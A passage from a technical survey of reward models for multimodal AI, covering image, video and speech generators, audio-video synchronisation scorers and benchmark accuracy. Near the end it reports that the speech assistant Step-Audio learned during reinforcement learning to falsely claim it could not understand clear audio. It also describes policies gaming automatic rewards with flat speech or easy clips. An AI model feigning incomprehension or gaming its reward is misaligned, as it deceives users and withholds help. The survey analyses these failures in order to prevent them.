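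They then used both kinds of scorer to train Molmo2-4B with GRPO, four answers at a time. The joint scorer raised the win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended questions about images, from 54.6% to 60.2%. The separate scorer raised it to 55.8%, even with the best of several training settings. Yang and colleagues attribute the joint scorer's larger gain to its direct comparison between answers. That may be right, but the separate Molmo2 scorer was much less accurate, which could explain the difference by itself. Repeating the experiment with the Qwen3-VL scorers, which were closer in accuracy, would be more informative.

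### Several scores instead of one

A single score is especially awkward for generated video, because a beautiful clip in which almost nothing moves may get the same total as a slightly blurry clip with convincing motion. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) addresses this with VideoReward, also known as VideoAlign, which outputs separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. VideoReward is a vision-language model with a scalar head for these scores, trained with a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that allows ties. The visual and motion scores come from positions before the prompt in the input, so the prompt cannot influence them, and a sharp clip of the wrong animal should still score well on visual quality.

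Suppose a still clip scores 2.0 for visual quality, −1.0 for motion and 1.0 for its match to the prompt, while a blurry moving clip scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. Both average 0.67. If the developer doubles the weight on motion, the averages become 0.25 and 0.70, and the moving clip wins. Bradley–Terry scores spread further apart on criteria that people agree about, so equal weights can give one criterion far more influence than another unless the developer first puts the scores on a common scale.

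VisionReward, from 2024, breaks the judgement into smaller parts. It asks a vision-language model dozens of yes-or-no questions about an image or clip, then adds up the answers with weights fitted to human preferences. A developer can see which answers lowered the total, but has to spend compute on every question.

For text answers about images, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, built a reward model called VL-MDR that gives 21 scores in a single pass. The criteria include object counting, common-sense reasoning and privacy. One part of the network looks at the question and picks the three most relevant criteria. Another part weights them, and the reward is

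R = α₁σ(s₁) + α₂σ(s₂) + α₃σ(s₃)

where the s values are the three scores and the weights α add up to 1. A question about how many cups are on a table might use counting, location and object attributes, and ignore privacy.

Chen and colleagues trained simpler versions on the same 200,000 pairs to see what helped. On VL-RewardBench, which tests how well models judge text answers about images, the version with a single score had an average accuracy of 60.9% across the three parts. Using 21 scores without separate labels for them raised the average to 65.9%, adding those labels raised it to 68.5%, and having the model also select the relevant criteria raised it to 70.0%.

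The 21 scores make the result easier to inspect, but a score labelled "safety" isn't necessarily a good measure of safety. About 10% of VL-MDR's criterion labels concerned safety and ethics, yet the model got only 51.2% of the safety comparisons right on Multimodal RewardBench, another test of judging answers about images. Two older scalar reward models got about 90%. Three AI models also produced the labels for each criterion, so the scores reflect how those models judge criteria such as counting or privacy.

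### Judges that write out their reasons

A generative reward model keeps the ordinary text output of the language model. In the simplest form, the input contains the prompt and two responses, and the model outputs the letter A or B. Training makes the correct letter more likely. Newer versions write an analysis before the verdict.

UnifiedReward, a vision-language model from 2025, was the first reward model to judge both text answers and generated media across images and video, according to Jin and colleagues. It can compare two responses or rate a single one. Its successor, UnifiedReward-Think, writes out its reasoning before deciding. In figures collected by *MSRL*, the newer model was 8.4 points more accurate on text answers about video, but only 1.6 points more accurate on generated images. It also had extra training, so the written reasoning may not explain all of the gain.

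Jin and colleagues trained their generative version, Omni-RewardModel-R1, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, using only 10,000 examples, about 3% of the scalar version's training data. For each pair, the model writes several analyses with verdicts, and GRPO reinforces the ones whose verdict matches the label, without checking the analysis itself. A judge that guesses will be right half the time, so training also reinforces the reasoning that came before lucky guesses.

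Omni-RewardModel-R1, the generative version, can't take audio as input. It averaged 60.2% on the benchmark's seven tasks without audio, while the scalar version averaged 64.8%. The generative version did better only on generated images, with 61.7% against 58.4%. The two versions started from different models and used very different amounts of data, so these results are weak evidence about which design is better.

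*MSRL* has a fairer comparison. It trained scalar and generative reward models from the same InternVL3.5 models on the same multimodal preference data. With 4 billion parameters, the scalar version was ahead on all five tests in the table below. With 8 billion, the results were mixed (accuracy in per cent):

| Test | Scalar | Generative | Generative, after MSRL training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers about images (VL-RewardBench) | 64.3 | 66.6 | 75.9 |
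| Text answers about video (ShareGPTVideo) | 74.5 | 80.6 | 85.5 |
| Generated images (GenAI-Bench) | 72.3 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| Generated video (GenAI-Bench) | 70.3 | 68.3 | 81.4 |
| Generated video (VideoGen-RewardBench) | 76.4 | 78.2 | 80.1 |

Writing out reasons seems to help with text answers if the model is large enough. The benefit is less clear for pictures, because the model may fail to detect a flaw in the picture, and reasoning can't correct for that.

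### Learning to judge from text

The last column of the table comes from a training method that relies mostly on text. Preference data for text is plentiful, and many of the skills a good judge needs, such as reading the request closely, checking claims and weighing one fault against another, don't depend on images.

MSRL starts with supervised training on 40,000 text comparisons that include written reasons. It then uses reinforcement learning on another 400,000 text comparisons, giving one point for a correct verdict and one for the right output format. The image encoder stays frozen during this stage.

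The second stage uses 20,000 comparisons involving images or video, but replaces each image or clip with a caption written by GPT-5. The model gets a small extra reward for naming the type of task before judging. The researchers then sampled several of the model's caption-based judgements per comparison, kept the ones that agreed with the majority verdict, and selected the most confident of these. The model learns to reproduce the selected judgements when given the original image or clip. The final stage is reinforcement learning on 20,000 comparisons with the original images and videos.

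Removing the text stage cut accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 75.9% to 68.8%, while removing the final multimodal stage cut it only to 72.6%. The larger drop slightly overstates the value of reinforcement learning on text, because the researchers also removed the initial supervised training. Even so, judging skills learned from text clearly carry over to images.

The text stage didn't change the image encoder, so what carries over to images can't be better visual perception. If a caption omits a flaw such as a sixth finger, the model also can't learn from that caption to look for it. This may be why the gain over the scalar model was 11.6 points on text answers about images but only 3.4 on generated images. *MSRL* also didn't train a scalar reward model on the same 400,000 text comparisons, so the result is better evidence for the extra data than for written judgements, and it doesn't show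 that scalar heads are obsolete.

### Omni-RRM from start to finish

In *Omni-RRM*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model for text answers about images, video and audio, using training pairs labelled entirely by AI models.

First, a stronger and a weaker model, such as the 7-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, answer the same question. Automatically labelling the stronger model's answer as the winner would often be wrong. When the 7B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5-Omni answered questions about audio, the labelling models preferred the smaller model's answer around 30% of the time.

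Two "teacher" models, GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro, judged every pair of answers separately. Each gave both answers an overall score from 0 to 10, named a winner, and wrote a comparison on five criteria: fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety. Kong and colleagues discarded a pair if the teachers disagreed or either called a tie, and averaged the teachers' scores for the rest. They also removed pairs whose answers were nearly identical or both poor, and explanations that contradicted their own verdict. The filtering removed 10% to 29% of pairs, depending on the source. About 41,000 remained, with 17,000 for images, 12,200 for video and 11,800 for audio.

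Requiring the two teachers to agree can make the labels much more accurate. If each teacher is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 56% of pairs and both are wrong on 6%, so 90% of the remaining labels are correct. But the filter doesn't remove mistakes that both teachers make. Four people checked 300 of the final pairs, and their majority verdict matched the label 83% of the time. The four agreed strongly with one another (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.81), so many of the mismatches are probably labelling errors rather than differences in taste. About half of the checked pairs were close calls, compared with 28% of the full dataset, so labels in the full dataset may be somewhat more accurate than 83%.

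Training then has two stages. Supervised training teaches Qwen2.5-Omni to imitate the teachers' output, and GRPO improves its verdicts. The reward in the second stage is

R = 0.5 × preference + 0.3 × explanation + 0.2 × format

with each part between −1 and 1. The preference part gives 60% of its weight to picking the right winner and 40% to matching the teachers' scores. Suppose the teachers scored answer A at 8 and answer B at 6. A judgement that gives them 7 and 6, picks A, and explains itself on all five criteria earns 0.98. One that gives them 6 and 7, picks B, and has an equally tidy explanation still earns 0.34.

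The explanation score is the weak point. It measures whether the text covers all five criteria and whether words of comparison such as "better" or "than" support the verdict, but not whether the explanation is true. A judge that invents an error in answer B and then picks A can still get full marks for its explanation.

The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version still improved on every test. The middle column shows a version trained to give verdicts without explanations:

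| Test | Before training | Verdict only | Omni-RRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (VL-RewardBench) | 57.8 | 64.0 | 67.1 |
| Images (Multimodal RewardBench) | 57.5 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| Video (ShareGPTVideo) | 66.3 | 68.7 | 80.2 |
| Audio (spoken prompts) | 62.4 | 64.3 | 66.8 |
| Average | 61.0 | 64.4 | 71.8 |

The average gain is 10.8 points. The abstract gives it as "17.7% absolute", but that is the relative increase. Supervised training alone reached 63.7%, so most of the gain came with GRPO. Producing explanations evidently helped as well, even though the reward did not require them to be true.

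The video result needs some caution because the test includes only pairs with a large gap in ratings, which are easier to judge. The audio test uses synthetic speech, and its labels come from a text dataset.

Kong and colleagues also argue that training on several kinds of media at once helps with each of them. To test this, they retrained the 3-billion-parameter version on parts of the data:

| Training data | Images | Video | Audio |
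|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.7 | 58.1 | 58.7 |
| Images, video and audio | 58.5 | 67.4 | 65.1 |
| Images and audio | 55.7 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Video and audio | 53.0 | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| Audio only | 52.4 | 65.8 | 63.8 |

The paper reports that every reduction in the training data lowered accuracy everywhere. But each reduction also left fewer training pairs, which could lower accuracy whatever kind of data was removed. Keeping the total number of pairs constant would separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its kind. The experiment also never removed only audio, so it can't show whether audio helps with images or video.

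Omni-RRM's video data mattered surprisingly little for its performance on video. Removing all 12,200 video pairs lowered its video score by only 0.4 points, and a model trained only on audio still gained 7.7 points on the video test. Much of what Omni-RRM learned was apparently how to compare two written answers, whatever they were about, which fits with the *MSRL* results. The image data mattered more, since without image pairs the model ended up slightly worse on images than before training.

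### Choosing a design

Chen and colleagues timed several 7-billion-parameter reward models on VL-RewardBench using the same type of GPU. The scalar ones, including VL-MDR, took 0.22 to 0.27 GPU-hours and the generative ones 0.40 to 0.52. This roughly twofold difference is for comparing one pair of responses at a time. In GRPO with eight responses per prompt, a scalar reward model needs eight passes, while a judge that compares every pair needs 28 comparisons. At the measured speeds of VL-MDR and UnifiedReward-Think, the generative judge would use about 17 times as much GPU time. Comparing seven responses with the eighth reduces this to about four times, but the scores then depend heavily on which response the others are compared with.

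Best-of-N has the same problem on a smaller scale. Using Omni-RRM to choose among five answers improved accuracy by 0.6 points on an image benchmark, 0.9 on video and 1.7 on audio-visual questions, compared with taking the most common answer. Few users would wait for gains that small, since each comparison took 3.6 to 4 seconds on a consumer graphics card and comparing all ten pairs among five answers would take over half a minute.

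Differences in benchmark accuracy may also matter less than they seem. Chen and colleagues used several reward models to label pairs for DPO and trained the same assistant on each set. VL-MDR scores 71.8% on VL-RewardBench and MM-RLHF-Reward only 51.0%, yet the assistant's WildVision score rose from 54.9 to 68.3 with VL-MDR's labels and to 67.1 with MM-RLHF-Reward's. This suggests that a less accurate reward model is often good enough for labelling ordinary pairs.

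Written judgements are most useful for auditing, where someone checks why a response won. A reader can compare a claim such as "answer B miscounts the chairs" with the picture. The claim may not be what decided the verdict, so an auditor should also edit the response, for instance by correcting the chair count, and see whether the verdict changes. This test also works on scalar reward models.

| Design | Online training | Best-of-N | Auditing |
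|---|---|---|---|
| Image–text encoder (PickScore, HPSv2) | Very cheap, but unreliable on detailed prompts | Good for large numbers of images with short prompts | Poor |
| One scalar score (HPSv3, Omni-RewardModel-BT) | The usual first choice | Good | Poor |
| Joint scoring (Yang and colleagues) | Good for text answers, with each group scored together | Best for several answers about one long video | Poor |
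| Separate scores (VideoReward, VL-MDR) | Good if the developer sets the weights carefully | Good, and the weights can suit the task | Fair: shows which criterion lost points, but not why |
| Written judgement (UnifiedReward-Think, Omni-RRM) | Expensive for large groups | Reasonable for a few candidates when speed doesn't matter | Best, if someone checks the reasons |

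## Rewards for speech, sound and combined audio and video

Many text-to-speech systems now work like language models. A network reads a script and a short recording of the target voice, then predicts a sequence of audio tokens, which a decoder turns into sound. Developers can train such a network with GRPO, much as they would a chatbot, but they need a score for how the result sounds, and few have had data on listeners' preferences from which to learn one. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) screened about 500 papers for *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio, half of them about analysing emotion. Without such preference data, developers have often combined automatic measurements into a score.

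### Three automatic measurements

The speech company Inworld took this approach, and *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) gives the formula. After the policy generates a clip, three other models score it:

| Part | What it measures | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Word error rate (WER) when the speech recogniser Whisper transcribes the clip | exp(−2.5 × WER) |
| Speaker similarity | Cosine similarity c between vectors for the generated voice and the reference voice | (c + 1) / 2 |
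| Predicted quality | DNSMOS, a network's estimate of how listeners would rate the sound from 1 to 5 | (DNSMOS − 1) / 4 |

WER is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the script. Inworld added the three contributions with equal weights.

The parts of Inworld's reward have equal weights, but the policy has much more to gain from speech that Whisper can transcribe than from slightly cleaner sound. If Whisper mishears one word in ten, the clip's reward falls by 0.22. The 0.085-point gap in DNSMOS between Inworld's best and worst audio decoders changes the reward by only 0.02. Inworld's version of GRPO also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so these differences keep their original size.

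Inworld first trained three copies of its smaller model, TTS-1, each rewarded on a different measurement, and each improved on the one it was trained on. A fourth copy, trained on the sum of the three measurements, improved on all of them. With the full training, average WER on English scripts fell from 7.9% to 6.3% for TTS-1 and from 6.9% to 5.1% for the larger TTS-1-Max. Because WER was part of the reward, these figures show that the optimisation worked but not that people liked the speech more.

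Inworld ran a blind listening test with about 20 people and just over 400 votes. TTS-1-Max won 71 of its 118 comparisons (60%) with three commercial rivals, which is decent evidence of the finished product's quality. But the test didn't include the models from before reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how much the reward contributed.

### Speech that scores well and sounds worse

Suppose the policy generates two readings of a 20-word line from a comedy. One includes a laugh, and Whisper gets two words wrong, so transcription contributes 0.78. A cosine similarity of 0.6 adds 0.80 and a DNSMOS of 4.0 adds 0.75, for a total of 2.33. The other reading is slow, flat and clearly pronounced. It has no transcription errors, a similarity of 0.7 and a DNSMOS of 4.2. Its total is 2.65, so training makes the flat reading more likely.

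Seed-TTS, a speech generator from 2024, was trained with rewards that included word error rate and speaker similarity. Broukhim and colleagues report that after reinforcement learning it spoke more slowly and pronounced words more clearly, but sounded less natural.

In *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the same pressures on human recordings using Expresso, a dataset in which four speakers read the same sentences in a default style and several others. Laughing readings had a word error rate (WER) 0.79 percentage points higher than the default readings, and clearly enunciated readings had a WER 1.06 points lower. Whispering reduced the similarity to a default recording of the same person by 0.31, and laughing by 0.19.

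In Inworld's formula, a laughing reading would lose about 0.02 for transcription and 0.10 for similarity. A whispered one would lose about 0.16 in total, nearly all of it for similarity. These figures are rough because the two companies' similarity models are alike but not identical. They suggest that expressive speech loses more for similarity than for transcription.

*TTS-1 Technical Report* proposes adding a style reward only when the script contains a tag such as "whispering", which is a partial remedy. But the style reward would have to exceed the 0.16 that a whisper loses elsewhere.

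Rewarding predicted quality may not make speech sound more human. DNSMOS was designed to evaluate noise suppressors, and a dull reading can be free of noise. In *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) tested two other quality predictors, NISQA and UTMOSv2, on synthetic conversations that listeners had rated for how human they sounded. The predictors' scores had slightly negative correlations with those ratings, from −0.10 to −0.19. On conversations from another generator, the correlations were positive but weak, from 0.16 to 0.25.

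MusicRL (2024) was an early example of combining automatic and human rewards for music generation. It used a score for how well the music matched its text prompt, a prediction of acoustic quality, and a reward model trained on people's choices between two clips. According to Broukhim and colleagues, the acoustic score corresponded to listeners' ratings of the music, but the text-match score did not. The people choosing between clips agreed with one another only 60% of the time, compared with 75% for text summaries. If every pair of clips divided people to the same degree, 60% agreement would mean a split of about 72 to 28, so even a reward model that always predicted the majority choice would match a single listener's choice only about 72% of the time.

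### Learning from listeners' ratings

Shen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained a reward model on listeners' judgements of conversational speech. Their main dataset has 6,579 synthetic dialogues averaging about 49 seconds, each rated by about seven people. The raters scored expressiveness, whether the expression suited the context, intonation, pacing, and sounds such as breaths and "um". They also marked mispronunciations and gave an overall score for human-likeness. The researchers kept a second set of 490 dialogues, from a different speech model, for testing.

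GSRM is a generative reward model that writes an analysis before its ratings. To create training examples, Shen and colleagues used software to locate each vowel in a recording and measure its pitch, loudness and length, including how the pitch and loudness changed. GPT-4o used these measurements and the transcript to write notes on each sentence. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the human ratings, and it wrote an explanation that led to them. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to produce the notes, explanation and ratings from the audio alone.

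For one clip, GSRM's output described an extremely high pitch in the word "think", but a language model predicted this detail rather than measuring it. GSRM also learned from explanations written to fit ratings that were already known. Someone auditing a score should measure the pitch instead of trusting the description.

The notes seem to improve the ratings. When Shen and colleagues trained the same starting model to give ratings without an analysis, its correlation with human-likeness ratings was 0.215 on the familiar speech generator and 0.252 on the unfamiliar one. GSRM, averaging 16 judgements per clip, reached 0.401 and 0.465. Removing the sentence-by-sentence notes from training lowered GSRM's correlation on the unfamiliar generator by about 0.08, and removing the pitch measurements lowered it by more than 0.12.

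Shen and colleagues compare GSRM's results with what they describe as upper bounds, 0.533 and 0.532, which are the correlations between the average ratings of two random halves of the human panel. A perfect judge could exceed these figures, because half a panel gives a noisier average than a full one. By the reliability formula given earlier, a half-panel reliability of 0.532 implies about 0.69 for the full panel. The expected correlation between two independent measures of the same quality is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so a perfect judge, with a reliability of 1, would reach √0.69, or about 0.83.

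By the same reasoning, with five raters per clip, one rater has a reliability of about 0.31 and should correlate with a separate five-person panel at √(0.31 × 0.69), or about 0.46. GSRM's 0.465 is close to what one extra listener would achieve. That is valuable in a reward model that can score thousands of clips, but far from enough to replace a panel.

Shen and colleagues then used GSRM to train a speech assistant with GRPO on 9,200 spoken prompts. The reward was the unweighted average of all GSRM's ratings and an additional rating of how conversational the wording was. A version of GSRM trained on AI-labelled transcripts supplied the additional rating, because a reply can have perfect intonation and still be worded too formally for conversation. The assistant produced four replies per prompt, and GSRM judged each reply several times to reduce noise (the paper gives both 20 and eight as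 the number of times).

On 50 new prompts, with five human raters for each pair of replies, the trained assistant won 82% of the comparisons for naturalness and the original won 12%. Even with so few prompts, the plausible range for the win rate is roughly 69% to 90%. The trained assistant also won clearly on tone, pacing and intonation. These human ratings are much better evidence of improvement than a rise in GSRM's own score. They don't show that the written analysis was necessary, because Shen and colleagues didn't train another assistant with a simpler reward.

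Averaging the ratings may also have lost some of GSRM's accuracy. The paper prints GSRM's complete judgements of two clips that people rated 2 and 3 for human-likeness. GSRM's overall ratings matched those scores, but the average of all seven of its ratings was 3.3 for the worse clip and 2.9 for the better one. The worse clip got 5 out of 5 for breaths and fillers because it had none. These clips came from different conversations, so GRPO would never compare them, but the same reversal could happen between two replies to one prompt. Giving more weight to the overall rating would make that less likely.

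### One preference model in place of three rewards

Fish Audio's previous speech generator, S2, used a transcription reward, a speech-quality model and a speaker-similarity reward. Han and colleagues dropped all three for Drama 3, which performs scripts with directions, such as to whisper one phrase, laugh at a certain point or do a softer second take. Besides the problems with transcription and similarity, they object that a quality model scores the whole utterance, so it can't reward a whisper for starting and ending on the right words.

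The replacement is a scalar reward model trained on people's choices between two takes. It is a smaller speech language model that uses the same audio tokens as Drama 3, so it can score a take without converting it to a waveform. Its input is the whole prompt, including the reference recordings, script and any directions, followed by the take. The score can therefore reflect whether the words and voice are right and whether the delivery suits the request.

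Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss with slightly softened labels and a small penalty on the squared scores. The Bradley–Terry loss alone leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. The penalty also discourages this constant, because for a given difference between two scores it is smallest when they are centred on zero.

Drama 3 doesn't train on the raw score. Han and colleagues first convert it to a standardised score z, using a fixed mean and standard deviation from held-out takes, and cut z off at −3 and 3. The reward for take i is its average predicted chance of beating the other takes for the same prompt:

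R(i) = average of σ(z(i) − z(j)) over all other takes j

If four takes have z scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their rewards are 0.85, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.15. If the first take's z score rises to 6, the cut-off reduces it to 3, and its reward rises only to 0.94. The policy therefore gains little from one extremely high score. Because the mean and standard deviation stay fixed, developers can see whether scores drift upward during training.

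Han and colleagues used the Expresso recordings to check whether the reward model takes account of directions. Each comparison is between a styled and a default reading of the same sentence by the same person. The table shows how often each score favoured the styled reading, in per cent:

| Style | Speaker similarity | Preference model, no direction | Preference model, style requested |
|---|---|---|---|
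| Whispering | 0.3 | 10.6 | 62.2 |
| Laughing | 6.1 | 27.1 | 64.4 |
| Sad | 3.9 | 13.1 | 54.3 |
| Happy | 22.1 | 29.5 | 38.5 |
| Confused | 10.7 | 16.3 | 26.2 |
| Clearly enunciated | 38.0 | 6.6 | 8.1 |

The direction makes a large difference for whispering, laughing and sadness. For the other three styles, the preference model usually favours the default reading even when the script asks for the style. For clear enunciation, it does worse than the similarity score it replaced. Its training data may contain few requests for clear enunciation, or the people who made the choices may dislike it. Either way, training on this reward would probably make Drama 3 worse at enunciating clearly when directed to.

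Removing the transcription reward didn't make the speech harder to understand. On the standard Seed-TTS-Eval test, the word error rate of the model's first attempts at English sentences fell from 3.49% before reinforcement learning to 2.20% after it. The share of attempts that failed basic checks, such as those for silence or runaway length, fell from 3.40% to 1.84%. After Fish Audio regenerated the failed attempts, the word error rates before and after reinforcement learning were almost the same, at 1.60% and 1.54%. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding failed attempts, which listeners presumably disliked when they made the training comparisons.

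Reinforcement learning may have reduced Drama 3's voice similarity. On a voice-cloning test with one reference recording, Drama 3 scored 0.605, while three other systems scored between 0.694 and 0.729. The report doesn't give Drama 3's score on this test before reinforcement learning, so the architecture or the data could equally be the cause.

All of these results come from the developer, and the evaluation includes no human listening test. Han and colleagues also didn't train Drama 3 with the old rewards for comparison. The Expresso experiment is good evidence that speaker similarity is the wrong reward for a whisper, but whether listeners prefer the model trained without it remains untested.

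### One total for picture and sound

A generator that produces video with its soundtrack needs rewards for the picture, the sound, the match to the prompt and the synchronisation between the two. The simplest approach is to add them up. Suppose a developer gives the picture a weight of 0.4 and everything else a weight of 0.2, and two clips for the same prompt score as follows:

| | Picture | Sound | Text match | Synchronisation | Weighted total |
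|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Clip B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Clip A wins even though its soundtrack is mostly hiss. With equal weights, clip B would win by 0.70 to 0.69. But whatever the weights, a single total can't show that clip A's picture is worth reinforcing and its soundtrack is worth avoiding.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OmniNFT*, found that video and audio rewards often conflict. They generated eight clips for each of 175 prompts and calculated separate advantages for video and audio. In nearly half of the clips, one was positive and the other negative. In their example, a clip has an advantage of −0.4 for video and 0.3 for audio. These sum to −0.1, so ordinary training would slightly discourage both the video and the good soundtrack.

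Their method, OmniNFT, relies on the structure of LTX-2, an open generator with one branch for video and another for audio. The branches exchange information through attention layers. Zhang and colleagues use existing models as rewards. VideoAlign and HPSv3 score the picture, Audiobox Aesthetics scores the sound, CLAP scores how well the sound matches the text, and Synchformer estimates how far sound and picture are out of step. They compute an advantage for each reward separately and send it to the branch it concerns:

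video branch: video advantage + synchronisation advantage

audio branch: audio advantage + synchronisation advantage

If the example clip had a synchronisation advantage of 0.2, the video branch would receive −0.2 and the audio branch 0.5. Both branches receive the synchronisation advantage because either one can cause a mismatch. If the sound of a door slamming comes too late, for example, the generator can change the timing of either the sound or the door's movement.

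Even with separate advantages, training one branch can affect the other because the two are connected. Zhang and colleagues found that updates meant for the video also disturbed early layers of the audio branch, which mainly shape the sound itself. They reduced that influence by 10% in the first ten layers. They also used the generator's attention patterns to locate the parts of the picture that produce sound, such as a speaker's mouth, and gave those parts more weight.

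| Version of LTX-2 | Visual quality | Audio quality | Audio–text match | Estimated offset (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.04 | 5.20 | 0.412 | 0.569 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3.21 | 5.52 | 0.428 | 0.412 |
| With separate advantages | 3.26 | 5.40 | 0.430 | 0.322 |
| Also protecting early audio layers | 3.25 | 5.92 | 0.438 | 0.334 |
| Also weighting sound sources | 3.33 | 5.72 | 0.445 | 0.269 |

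Using separate advantages improved synchronisation but slightly lowered audio quality, which is surprising because the method was meant to stop the picture's score from interfering with the sound. Audio quality improved only after Zhang and colleagues protected the early audio layers. This suggests that results depend on which layers the reward affects as well as how it is calculated.

Visual quality, audio–text match and the estimated offset were all training rewards, so they were almost bound to improve. JavisScore, a synchronisation measure not used as a reward, fell from 0.192 to 0.185 with ordinary reinforcement learning and rose to 0.220 with the full method. One measure of the match between text and video fell from 0.272 to 0.261. Zhang and colleagues report no human comparison. The offset in particular is a poor predictor of what people notice.

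### Whether the sound fits the action

Synchformer estimates a time shift between sound and picture. That works for a film whose soundtrack is off by half a second, but generated clips can have errors that no single shift describes, such as a voice that continues after the speaker's mouth has closed or a ball that bounces three times but makes only two sounds.

In *SyncReward*, Guan, Ba and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of how well sound and picture are synchronised in generated video. They generated about 10,000 clips with each of eight systems, including Veo 3, Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0. The clips cover speech, discrete events such as impacts, musical instruments and ambient sounds with a visible source. Five professional annotators watched each clip and first decided whether the sound was related to the scene. If it was, they rated synchronisation as 0 (clearly off), 1 (partial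 or uncertain) or 2 (good).

To train their scorer, Guan and colleagues first split 2.2 million real clips into short segments and trained a video encoder and an audio encoder to match each video segment with its own audio. The mismatched examples used audio from other clips and from other moments in the same clip. The second kind matters most here because the matching and mismatched audio may contain the same violin and differ only in timing. They then froze the encoders and trained a small network on the human ratings, using a loss on the rating itself and a Bradley–Terry loss on the order of each pair.

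On a separate set of 1,000 clips, SyncReward ranked 79% to 86% of pairs the way people did, depending on the type of sound, compared with 60% to 71% for Synchformer. Much of the improvement comes from the training data. Across the four types of sound, the general model Qwen3-Omni averaged 64% without special training and 80% after training on the same ratings as SyncReward. SyncReward averaged 83% with a far smaller network.

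Guan and colleagues also used several scorers to improve LTX-2.3, a newer version of the generator in the OmniNFT experiment. They tried both Best-of-16 and reinforcement learning:

| Score used | Offset, Best-of-16 | Human preference, Best-of-16 | Offset, trained | Human preference, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 32.3% | 0.327 | 32.3% |
| Synchformer | 0.125 | 38.9% | 0.185 | 45.0% |
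| SynthSync | 0.267 | 52.6% | 0.417 | 53.7% |
| SyncReward | 0.205 | 63.7% | 0.187 | 65.8% |

Training with Synchformer produced the smallest offsets, as expected, because Synchformer also estimates the offset. People still much preferred the clips from SyncReward. Training with SynthSync, a scorer based on a language model, made the offset worse than in the original generator, but people preferred those clips to the ones from Synchformer too. The paper describes the preference scores as provisional because they rest on comparisons with the original generator rather than between every pair of methods. The gap between Synchformer and SyncReward is large enough that their order would probably hold in a fuller test. This makes OmniNFT's halved offset less impressive, since the method with the smallest offsets did not produce the clips people preferred.

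SyncReward can't be the only reward for a video generator. Guan and colleagues deliberately excluded picture quality and faithfulness to the prompt from the ratings, and they restricted the score to clips whose sound is related to the scene. A generator trained on it alone could learn to produce clips that are easy to synchronise, such as a static shot of a humming refrigerator. The generator also needs other rewards, preferably with the separate advantages that OmniNFT uses.

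### Assistants that watch and listen

Assistants that answer questions about video can often guess the sound from the picture. If a dog on the screen has its mouth open, "the dog is barking" is likely to be right. A reward that only checks whether the answer is right will reinforce a correct guess even if the assistant ignored the soundtrack.

*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (September 2026) reports that none of six training variants removed this kind of cross-modal shortcut. One judge in the paper also awarded the visual-content score about three times as often as the audio-content score.

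An imbalance like that can leave GRPO training with little signal from the audio score. Suppose a judge gives a visual point to 30% of answers and an audio point to 10%. In a group of eight independent answers, the chance that none earns the audio point is 43%, compared with only 6% for the visual point. When none earns the audio point, all eight have the same audio score, so the audio part adds nothing to their advantages. Doubling the weight on audio doesn't help in those groups because the audio scores are still equal. Sampling 16 answers would lower the 43% to 19% but take twice the compute.

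Better prompts are probably an easier fix. A developer can ask about sounds from outside the frame, such as a doorbell, or replace the dog's bark with silence, so that the answer can't be guessed from the picture. The same clips make a good test of the reward model, which should prefer "the dog makes no sound" when the soundtrack is silent. Omni-RRM's improvement on audio was measured with spoken versions of text prompts, so it doesn't show whether the model can do this.

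A reward model also needs the audio to detect when an assistant falsely claims not to have understood it. Broukhim and colleagues describe how Step-Audio, a speech assistant, learned during reinforcement learning to ask users to repeat themselves, or to claim that it couldn't understand clear audio. Read as text, such replies are polite and contain no obvious mistake. Step-Audio's developers collected them and added them as rejected examples when they next trained the reward model.

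## Testing the reward model before using it

The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy. Testers take pairs of responses that people have already compared and calculate the percentage of pairs in which the reward model picks the response people preferred.

If every pair has a winner, random guessing gets 50% accuracy. If some pairs are ties, chance accuracy depends on how the judge guesses. Guessing evenly between "first", "second" and "tie" gets 33%, but a judge that knows ties are rare can do better without looking at the outputs. If 12% of pairs are ties, flipping a coin between "first" and "second" gets 44%. A judge that never calls a tie can't exceed 88%, however good it is at picking winners.

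Noisy labels also lower the highest achievable score, since even a judge that always picks the majority favourite will disagree with some individual raters.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a test has 800 pairs in which one response has an obvious fault and 200 in which both responses are good. A reward model that is right on 90% of the first group and 50% of the second has an accuracy of 82%. Training on its scores soon removes the obvious faults, and from then on nearly every comparison is between two good responses. The reward model does no better than chance on these, although its accuracy on the test is still 82%.

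Stricter measures help a little. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) describes one called Acc+, which counts a prompt as correct only if the reward model ranks all of its pairs correctly. With three pairs per prompt and independent errors, 80% pairwise accuracy would give an Acc+ of 51%. The benchmark that uses it, MM-RLHF-RewardBench, has 170 samples, so an ordinary accuracy of 80% on it has a margin of error of about 6 points.

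Two of the six benchmarks Yang and colleagues used for their joint scorer measure best-of-4 accuracy, where the reward model must pick the best of four responses and chance is 25%. This is closer to how developers use reward models, but it doesn't solve the problem unless the four responses are about as good as those the policy will produce.

### VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench

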